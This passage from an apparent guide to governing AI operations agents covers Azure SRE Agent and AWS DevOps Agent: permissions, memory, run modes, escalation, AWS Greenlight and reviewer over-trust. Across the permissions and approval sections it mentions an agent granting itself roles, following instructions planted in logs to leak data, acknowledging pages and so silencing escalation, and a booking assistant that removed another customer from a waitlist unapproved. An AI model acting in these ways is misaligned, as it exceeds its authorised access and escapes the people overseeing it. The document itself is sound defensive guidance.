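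Lowering the cap is riskier. Microsoft's instructions indicate that if a customer sets it below what the agent has already used, the agent stops working until the next month. The display could also mislead an operator checking how much is left, because the monthly limit it shows combines the fixed charge with the adjustable part. With a cap of 500 units, it would presumably show about 3,420. Microsoft provides a daily chart that makes sudden jumps easier to see.

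Microsoft doesn't specify what happens to a run that reaches the cap partway through. A diagnosis can wait, but a repair that stops between the change and the check leaves the system in an unverified state. Teams that let the agent make repairs should test what happens at the cap by setting a low one in a test environment. They should also check that alerts still reach a person once the agent has stopped.

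AWS customers face the opposite risk because they cannot set a monthly cap, according to AWS re:Post. The newsletter *AWS for the Real World* lists this among the product's drawbacks. Customers can set budget alerts, but these only send a warning. If a noisy alarm kept three investigations running at once, it could cost about $90 an hour, or $2,150 a day.

AWS re:Post also suggests limiting how many investigations run at once to reduce costs during a storm of alerts. This slows spending, but it saves money only if some of the waiting investigations never run. Merging alerts or fixing the noisy alarm saves more. AWS also offers a skill that it says estimates an investigation's cost before the first billable query, so the team can decide whether to proceed. Overnight, an investigation that needs this decision may be delayed until someone wakes up.

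### What remains after a run

Whatever an agent carries over to its next run is in stored files.

AWS DevOps Agent keeps two main kinds of knowledge. One describes the customer's systems and how to examine them. According to AWS's *Learned Skills*, from April 2026, the learning agent maps the customer's services for use in investigations, including the path of important requests, such as a checkout. It redraws the map when the customer adds, changes or removes an integration. The learning agent also writes advice on using its tools, such as which log queries work, and updates it after every 30 investigations. In August AWS moved this knowledge into memory stores, which are collections of text files.

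The other kind is a history of past causes. According to AWS's *DevOps Agent Memories*, each file in a store called "monitors" covers one alarm and lists the types of causes behind its past incidents, with evidence from each investigation. The learning agent updates the store once a day if there have been investigations in the past two weeks. When an alarm fires again, the agent reads that alarm's file before triage.

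Azure SRE Agent has a similar memory. According to Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge*, the agent adds to this memory after each conversation and searches it along with the team's documents and facts that users have told it to remember. Its answers link to their sources, so an engineer can check whether a recommendation comes from a written runbook or from the agent's account of an earlier conversation.

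Microsoft has also added Deep Context, which it says lets the agent read the customer's code and build up memory between incidents. This reading probably uses units too, since background work is billable.

### How a wrong diagnosis comes back

Suppose the agent investigates the shop's checkout on Monday and names a full connection pool as the root cause. An engineer enlarges the pool, the alert clears and the run ends as "completed". The next day the learning agent records "connection pool too small" in the alarm's file. The real fault, a software release that never returns its connections to the pool, is still there.

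On Thursday the larger pool fills up and the alarm fires again. The agent reads the file, checks the pool first and finds it full, as expected. It reaches the same wrong conclusion as on Monday, but faster, and the file now cites two investigations. A new engineer would probably think the second investigation confirmed the first, although it started from the first one's answer.

AWS deletes a file from this store if it goes two weeks without an update. This removes old information, but it can also keep wrong diagnoses longer than correct ones. If a wrong diagnosis never leads to a lasting repair, the incident keeps recurring, and each recurrence can renew the file. A correct diagnosis of a fault that returns once a month is deleted before the agent can use it. A runbook is a safer place than the agent's memory to record diagnoses of rare faults.

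AWS's agent checks some of what it learns. When it writes advice on using tools and has access to the live systems, it tests each pattern, leaves out any it disproves and uses cautious wording for any it can't confirm. *DevOps Agent Memories* describes no such test for the causes of past incidents, which would be harder to check because the incidents are over.

Microsoft had a related problem with its first memory system, which learned from the agent's past sessions. The agent was still limited, so its sessions taught it little of use, a cycle Microsoft sums up as "Garbage in, garbage out." The system also searched for memories with similar wording, but two descriptions of the same fault can look quite different. Microsoft replaced the system with files, which should help the agent find the right memory, though that memory may still be wrong.

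### Finding and removing a bad memory

An operator can read the file for the checkout alarm in AWS's web app, under the Memories tab of the Knowledge page. The operator should check whether each investigation found its own evidence or only repeated an earlier conclusion. AWS keeps every version of a file, so the operator can also see when the wrong cause first appeared.

Each file has a switch that makes the agent ignore it without deleting it. The operator can test the checkout file's effect by turning it off, having the agent investigate again and checking whether it still identifies the pool as the cause. To change or delete the file, the operator asks the agent in chat, for example to add a note that the alarm is unreliable during releases.

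Deleting the file may not be enough. The learning agent reviews recent investigations every day, and Monday's investigation still contains the wrong diagnosis, so the agent could write the same entry again. The operator should also submit corrective feedback on the investigation. AWS keeps the resulting lesson under the same alarm in a separate store, called "Reflections", for use in later investigations.

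In Azure SRE Agent, the Session Insights page lists summaries of past conversations, each with a button that opens the original. Microsoft's instructions for the page explain how to create and read summaries but not how to delete them. An operator who finds a wrong summary can still save a correction as a user memory, one of four memory types Microsoft describes. The operator can then ask the agent about the incident to see which version it uses.

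## Deciding what the agent may read and change

An agent that repeatedly misdiagnoses an outage as a connection pool problem wastes an engineer's time. If it can also resize the pool, restart the database or edit the alarm, the same mistake can cause a second outage. Restricting the agent's permissions limits that damage, even when the model doesn't follow the instructions in its prompt.

### The parts of a permission

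A permission has four parts: the identity the agent uses, the systems it can reach, the operations it may perform there and how long the access lasts. At the online shop, the team might let an identity called "checkout-investigator" read the checkout service's logs and measurements for one hour. The same identity would be much riskier if it could read data from every system the company runs, or if its access lasted until someone remembered to remove it.

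Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. A diagnosis mostly needs read access, which lets the agent look at data and settings without changing them. A repair needs write access, which covers both changes that are easy to undo and changes that may be permanent. For example, an engineer can remove two newly added copies of a program in a minute but may never recover a deleted database.

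Running an agent under the account of whoever sets it up is simplest, but the agent's changes then appear in the logs under that person's name, its access grows when the person is promoted, and it may stop working when the person leaves. Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent, which reviews sign-in policies, can instead have its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's directory of people and programs. An administrator can then tell the agent's activity apart from the staff's and disable the agent without locking anyone out. The agent also needs little write access, because it creates policies only in report-only mode.

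### AWS: a role with a ceiling

AWS DevOps Agent works inside an Agent Space, which groups the cloud accounts, connected tools and users for one agent set-up. The customer creates the Agent Space in one AWS account and can connect others. In each account, the agent has a separate role, which is a set of permissions that a program takes on for a limited session. Companies often keep production, testing and payroll in separate accounts. If the customer never connects the payroll account, the agent has no role there.

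By default, the role allows AWS's long list of read operations, most of which apply to every resource in the account. It also lets the agent open support cases.

AWS adds a second layer, called a permission guardrail. Each time the agent takes on a role, it passes along a policy that limits what it can do in that session. The agent can perform only the operations allowed by both the role, which the customer controls, and the guardrail, which AWS controls.

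*G* contains the default read operations and a few extras that stay off until the customer adds them to the role. According to AWS, the extras are reading files in S3, its storage service, and viewing details of Direct Connect, its private network lines. The agent can't overwrite a file, shut down a server or delete a database entry, even if the role allows it, because those operations are outside *G*.

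Suppose that during the checkout investigation the agent needs to read a file listing the changes in the 1:40 release, stored in an S3 bucket (a container for files). Every layer has to allow the request. The account has to be part of the Agent Space. The role has to allow reading from that bucket, which it doesn't by default, so the team has to have added the permission beforehand. The guardrail also has to allow it, and it does. The bucket may have its own policy too, and an explicit refusal there would override the other layers.

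| Request | Account in the Agent Space? | Role allows it? | Guardrail allows it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the checkout error rate | Yes | Yes, by default | Yes | Works |
| Read the release file | Yes | Only if the team adds it | Yes | Works after the addition |
| Overwrite the release file | Yes | Yes, if the team adds it | No | Fails |
| Read a payroll file | No | No role exists | Not relevant | Fails |

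The guardrail protects customers who grant the agent too much write access, but it does little about excessive read access. AWS explains how to narrow the role by service, region, tag or name, for example to functions whose names start with "production-". It warns that the agent's map of the application does not show everything the agent can reach, so an operator has to check the policies to see its full access.

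One of AWS's sample policies needs testing before anyone relies on it. It is meant to let the agent list only servers tagged "production", but the operation for listing servers has traditionally not supported conditions on tags. If it still doesn't, the policy stops the agent from listing any servers, including the production ones.

A role can also be too narrow, and the agent may then miss a root cause outside it. If the role leaves out network settings, for example, the agent might identify a slow database as the cause when a firewall change is dropping half the traffic. A sensible boundary includes the systems a checkout request passes through, from the customer's browser to the database, and excludes the rest.

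Customers should also keep the role's permissions narrow, even for operations the guardrail already blocks, because AWS says it may expand the list of additional operations the guardrail permits. Suppose an engineer gives the role full access to S3, knowing that the guardrail allows only reads. If AWS later allowed writes too, the agent would gain write access without the customer changing any setting.

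AWS later introduced staged repairs for the agent, which need write access that this guardrail does not provide. A team that turns them on should find out which role makes the changes and what maximum permissions that role can have.

### Azure: assigned roles and borrowed access

Azure SRE Agent uses a managed identity, a type of account for programs. Azure manages the credentials, so nobody has to store a password. The agent starts with the Reader role, so it cannot change anything at first. The customer then assigns further roles for a single resource, a resource group or a whole subscription (Azure's billing unit). Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* recommends starting with a single resource, using resource groups for production and limiting subscription-wide access to development and testing.

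Once the agent has a write role, Microsoft says, "if you can run it in `az`, your agent can run it too", where `az` is Azure's general command-line tool. With the Contributor role on the shop's resource group, the agent could restart the checkout service, but it could also resize the database or change the network rules. If the team only wants restarts, a custom role with the restart operation and the necessary read operations is a better fit.

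Microsoft's examples of write commands include the one for assigning roles. The Owner role includes the right to assign roles, unlike Contributor. No outage investigation requires this right, and an agent with Owner could use it to give itself or another program more access, which makes every other limit on the agent temporary.

Microsoft blocks the agent from running `delete` or `remove` commands, regardless of role, and from using commands for Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and keys. These blocks are useful but limited. An agent can still take down the checkout by cutting the number of running copies to zero or overwriting a setting, and it can get secrets from other places. In Suri's Redis test, the agent fetched a working password as part of the repair.

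Roles that grant write access can also widen read access. A Contributor, unlike a Reader, can read a storage account's access keys, and whoever has the keys can usually open the files. According to Microsoft, read commands run immediately and without approval. A team that grants Contributor to let the agent restart things may not realise that it has also given the agent access to those keys.

The two companies enforce their limits in different places. AWS checks every request made under the role against its guardrail, however the agent came up with the request. Microsoft describes its blocks as acting on commands, so they may not stop the same deletion made another way, such as through a separate workflow. A ReadOnly lock on the resource is harder to bypass because Azure itself enforces it, but it protects the database's settings and not the records inside.

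When the agent lacks a permission, it can request approval to use an administrator's credentials. Suppose it has only Reader access and tries to restart the checkout service at 2:30, but Azure blocks the command. The agent explains why the command failed and shows a "Grant permissions" button. If an administrator clicks it, the agent runs the command again with the administrator's credentials, and the result includes the name of the person who authorised it. If the administrator isn't allowed to restart the service either, the command fails again. Only users with the SRE Agent Administrator role can give this approval, and they need a work or school account.

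A cautious team can keep the agent on the Reader role and grant it more access temporarily when a repair requires it, but someone then has to be awake to grant that access. According to Microsoft's tables, an agent that lacks the necessary role asks for temporary access even when the customer has set it to act without approval.

When an administrator lends the agent access to an Azure interface, such as `management.azure.com`, the agent gets all of that administrator's permissions there, not just those for the checkout service. Borrowing from an administrator whose roles cover only the shop is therefore safer than borrowing from one who runs the company's entire cloud. The team should also check how long the agent keeps the borrowed credentials before relying on the feature.

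### What read access can expose

An agent with read-only access can still leak the shop's data, even though it can't break the checkout. It needs to search the logs to do its job, and developers often log whole requests while they look for a bug. Those requests can contain customers' addresses, passwords or login tokens.

AWS's default list shows how hard it is to decide what an agent may read. The agent can see the names and descriptions of secrets in Secrets Manager, AWS's store for passwords, but not their contents. However, it can read values from Parameter Store, where teams keep settings and sometimes passwords. A password copied there from Secrets Manager loses its protection, and encrypting it helps only if the agent's role can't use the key. The agent can also read the execution history of automated workflows, which may include the data each step received, such as a customer's order.

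The default list also covers the web firewall's rules and records of which staff have access to what. Engineers need this information to find out why a request failed, but an intruder who took control of the agent could use it to identify accounts worth stealing.

An agent can spread the data it reads further than the team intended. AWS DevOps Agent posts its findings in tickets and Slack, where a log line with a customer's address may reach contractors who have no access to the logs. The agent can also keep the address in its memory. If the agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in the logs, the attacker can use the same routes to get data out.

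The team also needs to decide who can question the agent, because the agent looks things up with its own role rather than the asker's permissions. A new employee with no access to the production account could get the agent to read that account's logs. AWS lets customers choose which users and groups may open an Agent Space's web app. Sign-ins through the company directory last eight hours by default, and those through the administrator shortcut for initial set-up last 30 minutes. The team should give access to the web app only to people who could see the underlying data anyway, or narrow the agent's role.

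An engineer can easily test for leaks by putting a made-up password in a test log, starting an investigation into an error next to it, and then searching the ticket, the chat channel and the agent's memory for the password. If it turns up, the safest fix is to remove secrets before storing the logs. An instruction not to repeat passwords is also worth adding, but it doesn't stop the agent from reading them.

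### Tools that bring their own access

An agent often has permissions beyond its role in the cloud account. A connection to a ticketing system, code repository or chat service has its own credentials, and neither AWS's guardrail nor an Azure role limits what the agent can do with those credentials.

Suppose the shop's Azure agent has only Reader access, but someone has connected it to GitHub so that it can file bug reports. The connection also lets it start workflows, including one that releases a chosen version of the checkout to production using the workflow's own credentials. The agent can therefore replace the program running on a server, even though it doesn't have permission to restart that server.

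Microsoft allows this by design, presenting GitHub workflows and Logic Apps, Azure's automation tool, as ways for the agent to respond to an incident. A workflow can be safer than a write role if it does one fixed thing and accepts only approved versions. It becomes dangerous when the agent can edit the workflow file or choose which branch of code to release. Azure SRE Agent shows approval buttons only for operations on Azure infrastructure, so they won't prevent these mistakes.

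A team can find these routes by listing every connection with the identity it uses, the systems that identity reaches, the operations it can start and the date its credentials expire. For a workflow, the list should include what the workflow itself can do. In the shop's case, the row for GitHub would read "can file bug reports; can release to production", and somebody would probably question why that connection can release to production.

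### Proving rules with AWS Greenlight

Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that investigates failed payments has good reason to read customers' orders and to post updates to a channel that the shop shares with its payment supplier. But an agent that can do both can send customers' data to another company. Role-based access control can't easily prevent this, because it checks each request separately.

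AWS released Greenlight in preview on 1 December 2026 to help keep AI agents within company rules. It uses automated reasoning, in which software applies formal logic to work out what follows from a set of rules and assumptions. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that the agent starts with no access to any tool or network destination, and the team chooses what to open. A language model then drafts rules from the company's procedures, security standards, runbooks and records of past tool calls. Greenlight uses logic to look for rules that conflict and for ways the agent could reach something outside its approved access. Before accepting a proposed rule, the team can see which recorded calls it would have blocked.

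After approval, Greenlight installs the rules in a gateway or sandbox that sits outside the agent and checks every tool call. The agent can't edit the rules, and a misleading log line can't override them.

The hard step is translating a business policy into formal rules. In *Prove It, Part 2* (2026), Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues at AWS describe this translation as the basis for controlling what agents do. Suppose the shop's policy is "never restart the database during busy hours". The formal rule needs a list of databases, a definition of a restart and exact times. If the shop is busiest from six to ten in the evening, the rule might refuse any call to the restart tool for `checkout-db` when the hour is at least 18 and less than 22.

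Testing such rules one case at a time soon becomes impractical. With ten tools, there are a million possible sequences of six calls, even before the values in each call vary. A solver can check them all without trying each one. For the shop's data, it either finds a permitted sequence that posts to the shared channel after reading customers' orders or shows that none exists. The method is useful because it covers all the scenarios in its description at once. A single scenario proves very little, so Wheatley (2026) is wrong to write, in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, that a rule that holds in one scenario can be trusted in any.

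The guarantee covers only what that description includes. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson lists several gaps and praises AWS for acknowledging them in its documentation. The proof assumes that tools accurately report what they did, so it does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another spelling. The permission check applies only to the gateway that the customer names and does not rule out the agent reaching a different one. Some questions also have no conclusive answer.

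At the shop, a rule that protects `checkout-db` might miss a call that uses the database's network address. If the language model wrote the busy hours in UTC and the shop's customers are in California, the gateway would protect the database at the wrong time of day. Dickson says that mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right. A person who knows the shop has to read the rules, and will do it better with examples of blocked and permitted calls than with formulas.

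An agent can follow well-designed rules and still act on a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the rules let it roll the checkout back to the previous version when more than 5% of orders fail. The payment company has an outage, 8% of orders fail, and the agent wrongly blames last night's release. The rules allow a rollback, which fixes nothing and removes a security patch. The team could require more evidence first, such as a failure rate that rose within ten minutes of the release, but an outage that happened to start in those ten minutes would still meet that requirement.

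This weakens the numerical argument AWS used to promote the product. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 loops leaves a success rate of about 35%. The figure is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or 37%, if errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task. But Greenlight stops only errors that break a rule. If half of all errors do, and the agent recovers from every blocked call, the success rate rises to 0.9995<sup>1,000</sup>, or 61%. Shortening the task to ten steps, the limit for most agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues, raises it to 99% even at the original error rate.

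In *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026), AWS's director for the gateway product says Greenlight gives "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". That is plausible for calls that pass through the gateway and break a correctly written rule. In its press release, *亚马逊云科技推出Amazon Greenlight 让企业真正信任AI Agent*, AWS goes further and promises that agents will always stay within set boundaries. That also depends on the boundaries being complete.

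Dickson notes that AWS's AgentCore Policy already enforced rules outside the agent, and that Microsoft released a similar open-source toolkit in April. Greenlight adds a way to check the rules before they take effect, including rules that depend on earlier steps. It suits agents that a customer builds or runs behind the supported gateway or sandbox. A team that buys a finished operations agent has to find out whether the agent's calls go through either one. If they don't, the team should rely on roles and guardrails.

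### What governments advise

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published joint guidance on agents with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's summary (2026) advises against giving agents "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), lists privilege first among the security risks. It also recommends least privilege and strong identity management for each agent, according to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

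AWS's and Microsoft's agents fit part of this advice well, because both start without permission to change infrastructure and both have their own identities. AWS's read access fits less well. Its default role covers most of an account, which is hard to reconcile with the warning about broad access to sensitive data, and the customer has to narrow it. On Azure, the main weakness is that a busy team may move the agent from Reader to Contributor for a whole resource group because writing a custom role takes longer.

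The agencies are more cautious than the makers about what agents should do. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to deploy agents in stages and limit them to low-risk tasks, and Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that the tasks should ideally also be non-sensitive. Taken literally, this would rule out most incident response, since production logs are sensitive and a change to a failing checkout is not low-risk. A read-only agent with a narrow role fits the advice much better than one that repairs production by itself. The guidance is not binding, but a company that doesn't follow it should be able to explain why.

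Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies also list insecure third-party tools, alongside over-privileged agents, among the causes of compromise, and that they want people to approve high-impact actions. A booking assistant in Australia shows why an action's impact should be considered separately from the agent's access. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited a news report that the assistant had removed another customer from a gym's waiting list to get its user a place. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it.

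In 2020, before agents of this kind existed, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out a compatible approach in *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207). It calls for organisations to grant access one session at a time, with only the privileges the task needs. *Joint agency AI guidance*, a personal blog post on jcmunera.pages.dev, connects SP 800-207 to the joint agency guidance and advises teams to treat an agent as a service account "with extra failure modes". In practice, that means short-lived credentials, a register of identities and a check at every privileged call. AWS's session roles are close to this model. An Azure role assignment normally lasts until someone removes it, so the team needs to set a review date.

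For agents used in cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added in July that organisations may need live monitoring, logs of actions and a way to halt the agent. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the agency also recommends isolating agents and giving them more autonomy only as confidence in them grows. Removing a role halts an agent more reliably than asking it to stop, but it may not take effect at once because the agent's existing credentials can stay valid for a while. Removing the role also leaves the GitHub connection working. The shop's team should practise the whole shutdown, including every connected tool, and measure how long the agent can still make changes after the shutdown starts.

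## Deciding when the agent must ask a person

An agent may have permission to restart an online shop's checkout but still need a person's approval to do it. A separate setting, which Azure SRE Agent calls the run mode, determines whether the agent must ask first.

### Review and autonomous mode

According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, an agent in review mode investigates, chooses a repair and waits for an operator to approve or deny it. The operator sees what the agent found, what it proposes and any side effects, such as 30 to 60 seconds of downtime for a restart. In autonomous mode, the agent makes the change immediately and reports it afterwards.

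The run mode doesn't give the agent any access. For changes to Azure resources, the two settings combine as follows, according to the version of the documentation that Microsoft published in March 2026:

| | Review | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has the permission | Asks for consent, then acts | Acts at once |
| The agent lacks the permission | Asks for consent, then for temporary access | Asks for temporary access |

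Three of the four combinations need a person, so even an autonomous agent can wait all night if it has only the Reader role.

Only users with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve an action. According to Microsoft's *User roles*, the role also lets them rewrite response plans and stop or delete the agent. If a team wants every on-call engineer to be able to approve a restart at night, it has to give each of them all of these permissions.

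### Which mode is the default

New agents start in review mode, but this agent-level setting applies only to incident response plans and scheduled tasks that have no mode of their own. Microsoft lists autonomous as the default for every plan and task. An operator who looks only at the settings page could therefore see "Review" on an agent that restarts production servers without asking.

In March 2026, response plans defaulted to review, and the agent-level mode was a ceiling on autonomy, so no plan or task could be autonomous while that mode was set to review. By June, Microsoft had turned the ceiling into a fallback and made autonomous the default for response plans. A team that set up its agent in the spring may still be relying on the old ceiling, which now applies only to tasks that users without the Administrator role create through the API. Even then, the check happens only at creation,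 so switching the agent back to review later does not restrict existing tasks.

The quickstart plan, which handles the highest-priority alerts, is also autonomous, although Microsoft recommends review mode for production. This is harmless at first because the agent has only the Reader role. It becomes risky when someone grants the agent a write role, perhaps weeks later and without considering run modes.

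Before granting that role, an operator should open every response plan and scheduled task, check its autonomy level, and change or delete the quickstart plan. In a test environment, the operator should then create a fault that only a write operation can repair and see whether the buttons appear. The test is worth repeating every few months because the defaults have changed quickly.

### What the buttons don't cover

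The buttons cover only operations on Azure infrastructure, so the agent decides for itself, guided by the response plan, when to send emails, post to Teams and query outside data sources. In review mode it would ask before restarting the checkout, but it could tell the whole company, without anyone checking first, that the payment supplier had failed.

Customers can add two more controls. Tool access policies are rules that allow a tool by name, deny it, or require the agent to ask a person first. Hooks are scripts or model-based judges that evaluate a particular call in context. According to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, the agent applies hooks first, then policies, then each tool's own approval setting, and the run mode last.

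Because of this order, an "ask" rule makes the agent pause only in review mode; in autonomous mode the agent approves the call automatically. A team that writes "ask before sending email" but leaves its response plan on the default setting won't be asked. By contrast, Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, treats an "ask" rule as a refusal when no person is present, according to Google's *Policy engine*. In Docker's "restricted" mode for unattended runs, an agent carries out calls known to be safe and refuses the rest without asking.

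An "allow" rule skips approval even in review mode, and any user can add one for a single conversation. If these rules work as written, a colleague who can't press Approve can get the same result by allowing the tool. A global "deny" rule prevents that, but it blocks the tool for everyone. To have a person confirm every email in an autonomous plan, the shop needs a hook that returns "ask", which pauses the agent in both modes. A hook that returns "allow" overrides even a global "deny", so administrators have good reason to read each other's hooks carefully.

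### Are two to four weeks enough?

Microsoft advises customers to start in review mode, observe the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switch to autonomous mode for the triggers whose proposals they always approve.

Suppose the shop's agent proposes five repairs a week for one kind of alert, and after four weeks all 20 have been good. If the agent's true error rate is *e*, the chance of this record is (1 − *e*)<sup>20</sup>. That chance is still 5% when *e* is 14%, so the record can't rule out one bad repair in seven with much confidence. Ruling out an error rate above 1% at the same 5% threshold takes 299 good proposals in a row, which is more than a year at this pace.

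The bigger gap is rare faults, because a trial mostly shows how the agent handles ordinary weeks. A fault that occurs at random about once a quarter has a 27% chance of appearing in a four-week trial and a 14% chance in a two-week one. A yearly fault, such as an expired certificate, has about a 7% chance of appearing in four weeks. The number of cases is a better measure of a trial's length than the number of weeks, and the team can add rare cases by planting faults in a test environment or giving the agent records of old incidents.

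A team may watch the agent restart a program 20 times before letting it act without approval, but the autonomous setting applies to a trigger, not to a particular action. The same symptom may lead the agent to restart a program in one case and scale it up in another, which Microsoft presents as an advantage. On the 21st alert, the agent may therefore do something the team has never seen it do. A custom role that permits only restarts prevents this.

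### Who gets the call

A paging tool such as PagerDuty follows an escalation policy, which lists whom to call and in what order. In the usual scheme, described in Datadog's *Escalation Policies*, the tool moves to the next step if no one acknowledges the call within a set time.

The calls also stop when the agent acknowledges the incident. Azure SRE Agent picks up a PagerDuty incident within one or two minutes, according to Microsoft's *PagerDuty incidents*, and the response plan determines whether the agent acknowledges it. Check Point's *Acknowledge Alert* describes an automation step that acknowledges an incident without assigning it to anyone. A response plan can also have the agent retry its investigation several times before escalating. At up to ten minutes each, three retries could delay escalation by half an hour.

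PagerDuty's safeguard is a setting called Acknowledgement Timeout, which triggers an acknowledged incident again after a chosen number of minutes, as lupimiguel explains on the company's forum in *Opsgenie user so difficult to manage PagerDuty escalation policy etc*. The paging service incident.io restarts the sequence from the first person if the alert is still firing, according to *Repeating acknowledged escalations*. A team should check that its agent doesn't also acknowledge the repeated calls, because that would silence each one.

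PagerDuty's *Trigger Paige via Escalation Policy* states that the company's agent, Paige, works in parallel with the on-call responder and does not delay the call. This avoids having to decide when Paige should involve a person. The engineer loses some sleep, but the arrangement is safer for production incidents.

Sometimes the right person to ask is on another team. Microsoft's *PagerDuty (Preview)* distinguishes escalating an incident, which applies an escalation policy, from reassigning it, which gives it to someone else. If the agent suspects that a firewall change caused a checkout incident, it is usually better to add the network team as responders than to reassign the incident to them, because the checkout team will still have the incident if the suspicion is wrong. Microsoft says its agent can add responders through PagerDuty's tools.

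An engineer who needs help from outside the company can open an AWS Support case from AWS DevOps Agent, with the investigation log attached. According to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, customers on the Basic support plan can't open technical cases, and those on the Developer plan have to continue the correspondence on a separate site. Customers on other plans can chat with the support engineer next to the agent's timeline. Someone still has to be awake to open the case, and AWS's engineers know AWS better than they know the shop's checkout code.

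### An incident at 3 a.m.

Microsoft gives an example in which an alert for high memory use arrives at 3:47 a.m. and an agent in review mode "handles everything while you sleep", although the fourth step still requires a person's approval ("You approve").

Suppose the shop's checkout starts failing at 3:00 because the program is running out of memory. PagerDuty calls the engineer. At 3:02 the agent acknowledges the incident, which stops the calls. By 3:10 it has diagnosed the problem and decided to restart the program.

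| Time | Review, with an answer | Review, without an answer | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:00 | The engineer wakes up | The engineer sleeps through the first call | The engineer sleeps through the first call |
| 3:10 | The agent proposes a restart | The agent proposes a restart | The agent restarts the program |
| 3:12 | The engineer approves | Nobody sees the request | Checkout works, and the agent posts a report |
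| 3:14 | Checkout works | Checkout is still failing | The engineer is asleep |
| 7:00 | The engineer looks for the memory leak | The engineer finds four hours of failed orders | The engineer looks for the memory leak |

In the middle column, the agent diagnosed the problem correctly and followed the rules, but the shop would have been better off without it, because PagerDuty would have kept calling. Anyone who checked the incident during those four hours would have seen that the SRE agent had acknowledged it. Microsoft provides a dashboard count of incidents "Pending user action", but that count doesn't wake anyone. With a 15-minute Acknowledgement Timeout, PagerDuty would have started calling again at 3:17.

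Autonomous mode works better here because the restart was the right repair. Suppose instead that a colleague had saved a faulty setting at midnight, and that checkout reads this setting only when it starts. Checkout is slow but still serves most customers until the agent restarts it, which loads the faulty setting and takes checkout down completely. The agent's check after the repair should detect this, and what the agent does next matters more than the run mode. The shop loses little if the agent escalates at 3:12, but it could lose the night's sales if the agent keeps trying repairs while the incident is marked as acknowledged.

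Microsoft's *Run Modes* sets no time limit for answering an approval request. If an agent proposes an action at 3:10 and an engineer approves it at 7:00, the evidence behind it is nearly four hours old, and a colleague may have already fixed the fault. Approval requests should therefore expire, and the agent should check the situation again before sending a new one.

El Bruno (2026), in *What happens when nobody approves the agent*, built a small example with Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for writing agents. When the agent asks for approval, the user has five seconds to answer and gets five chances. If the user still hasn't answered, the program denies the request, on the principle that "Silence is not consent." The program enforces these limits, so the model can't extend them. After one refusal, the program also refuses everything else the agent requests for the same prompt, so that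 the agent can't wear the user down.

The example concerns a simulated share purchase, where doing nothing is safe. In an outage, automatic denial prevents an unapproved change but leaves the shop's checkout down, so it should also trigger a page to the next person. The blanket refusal would also need to change, because an engineer who rejects a restart in favor of a rollback doesn't want the program to reject the rollback.

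### What a hand-over must contain

The next person on the list, woken at 3:20, has to understand the incident within a minute or two. The shop's hand-over might look like this:

| The hand-over must give | At the shop |
|---|---|
| The effect on customers and when it began | A third of checkout attempts have failed since 3:00 |
| What happened, in order | Memory climbing since 1:30; no release in the past day |
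| The evidence, with links to the original records | Memory graph and error log |
| Causes the agent ruled out, and why | Database: connections and response times are normal |
| What the agent could not check | The payment supplier's systems |
| Every change so far and how to reverse it | None; the agent proposed a restart at 3:10 but did not carry it out |
| The decision needed and its deadline | Restart or not, before memory runs out at about 3:40 |
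| Who is responsible now | The second engineer, once that person accepts |

AWS's agent passes on the timeline, the affected resources, the relevant measurements and logs, recent changes, recommended actions and an assessment of the impact. AWS lists the recommended actions under "Remediation attempts", which could mislead because they may never have been tried. The person opening the case should state which ones were carried out.

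AWS's list has no entry for what the agent failed to find out. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, a Russian article about AI investigators in security centres, asks for an honest list of what remains unknown, along with the sequence of events and the original records. That list is probably the most useful entry for someone who has just woken up, because it shows where to look first. For the last row of the table, the agent should keep paging until a person accepts the incident, since a message in a chat channel doesn't hand it over if nobody reads it.

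### Do reviewers catch the agent's mistakes?

Approval protects a company only if the person approving notices when the agent is wrong. Antipov reports that analysts who were told "safe" by an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts who got no advice. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which Microsoft published about its own agent, reports a very similar figure from a randomised experiment.

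Bono recruited 167 outside security analysts and had each of them judge 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported. A control group of 52 saw nothing from the agent. A second group of 56 saw its verdicts and explanations, with the most suspicious emails first. The remaining 59 saw the emails in that order but didn't know an agent had sorted them. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and a correctly identified attack earned four times as many points as a correctly identified harmless email.

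The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono had to create errors. To make a false "not malicious" verdict, he reversed the verdict on a real attack and attached a plausible explanation from a similar harmless email. Each analyst's queue contained one such email and one harmless email falsely marked "malicious".

| The agent's verdict | Analysts' result | With the agent | Control group |
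|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Agreed | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Also got it wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | Agreed | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |

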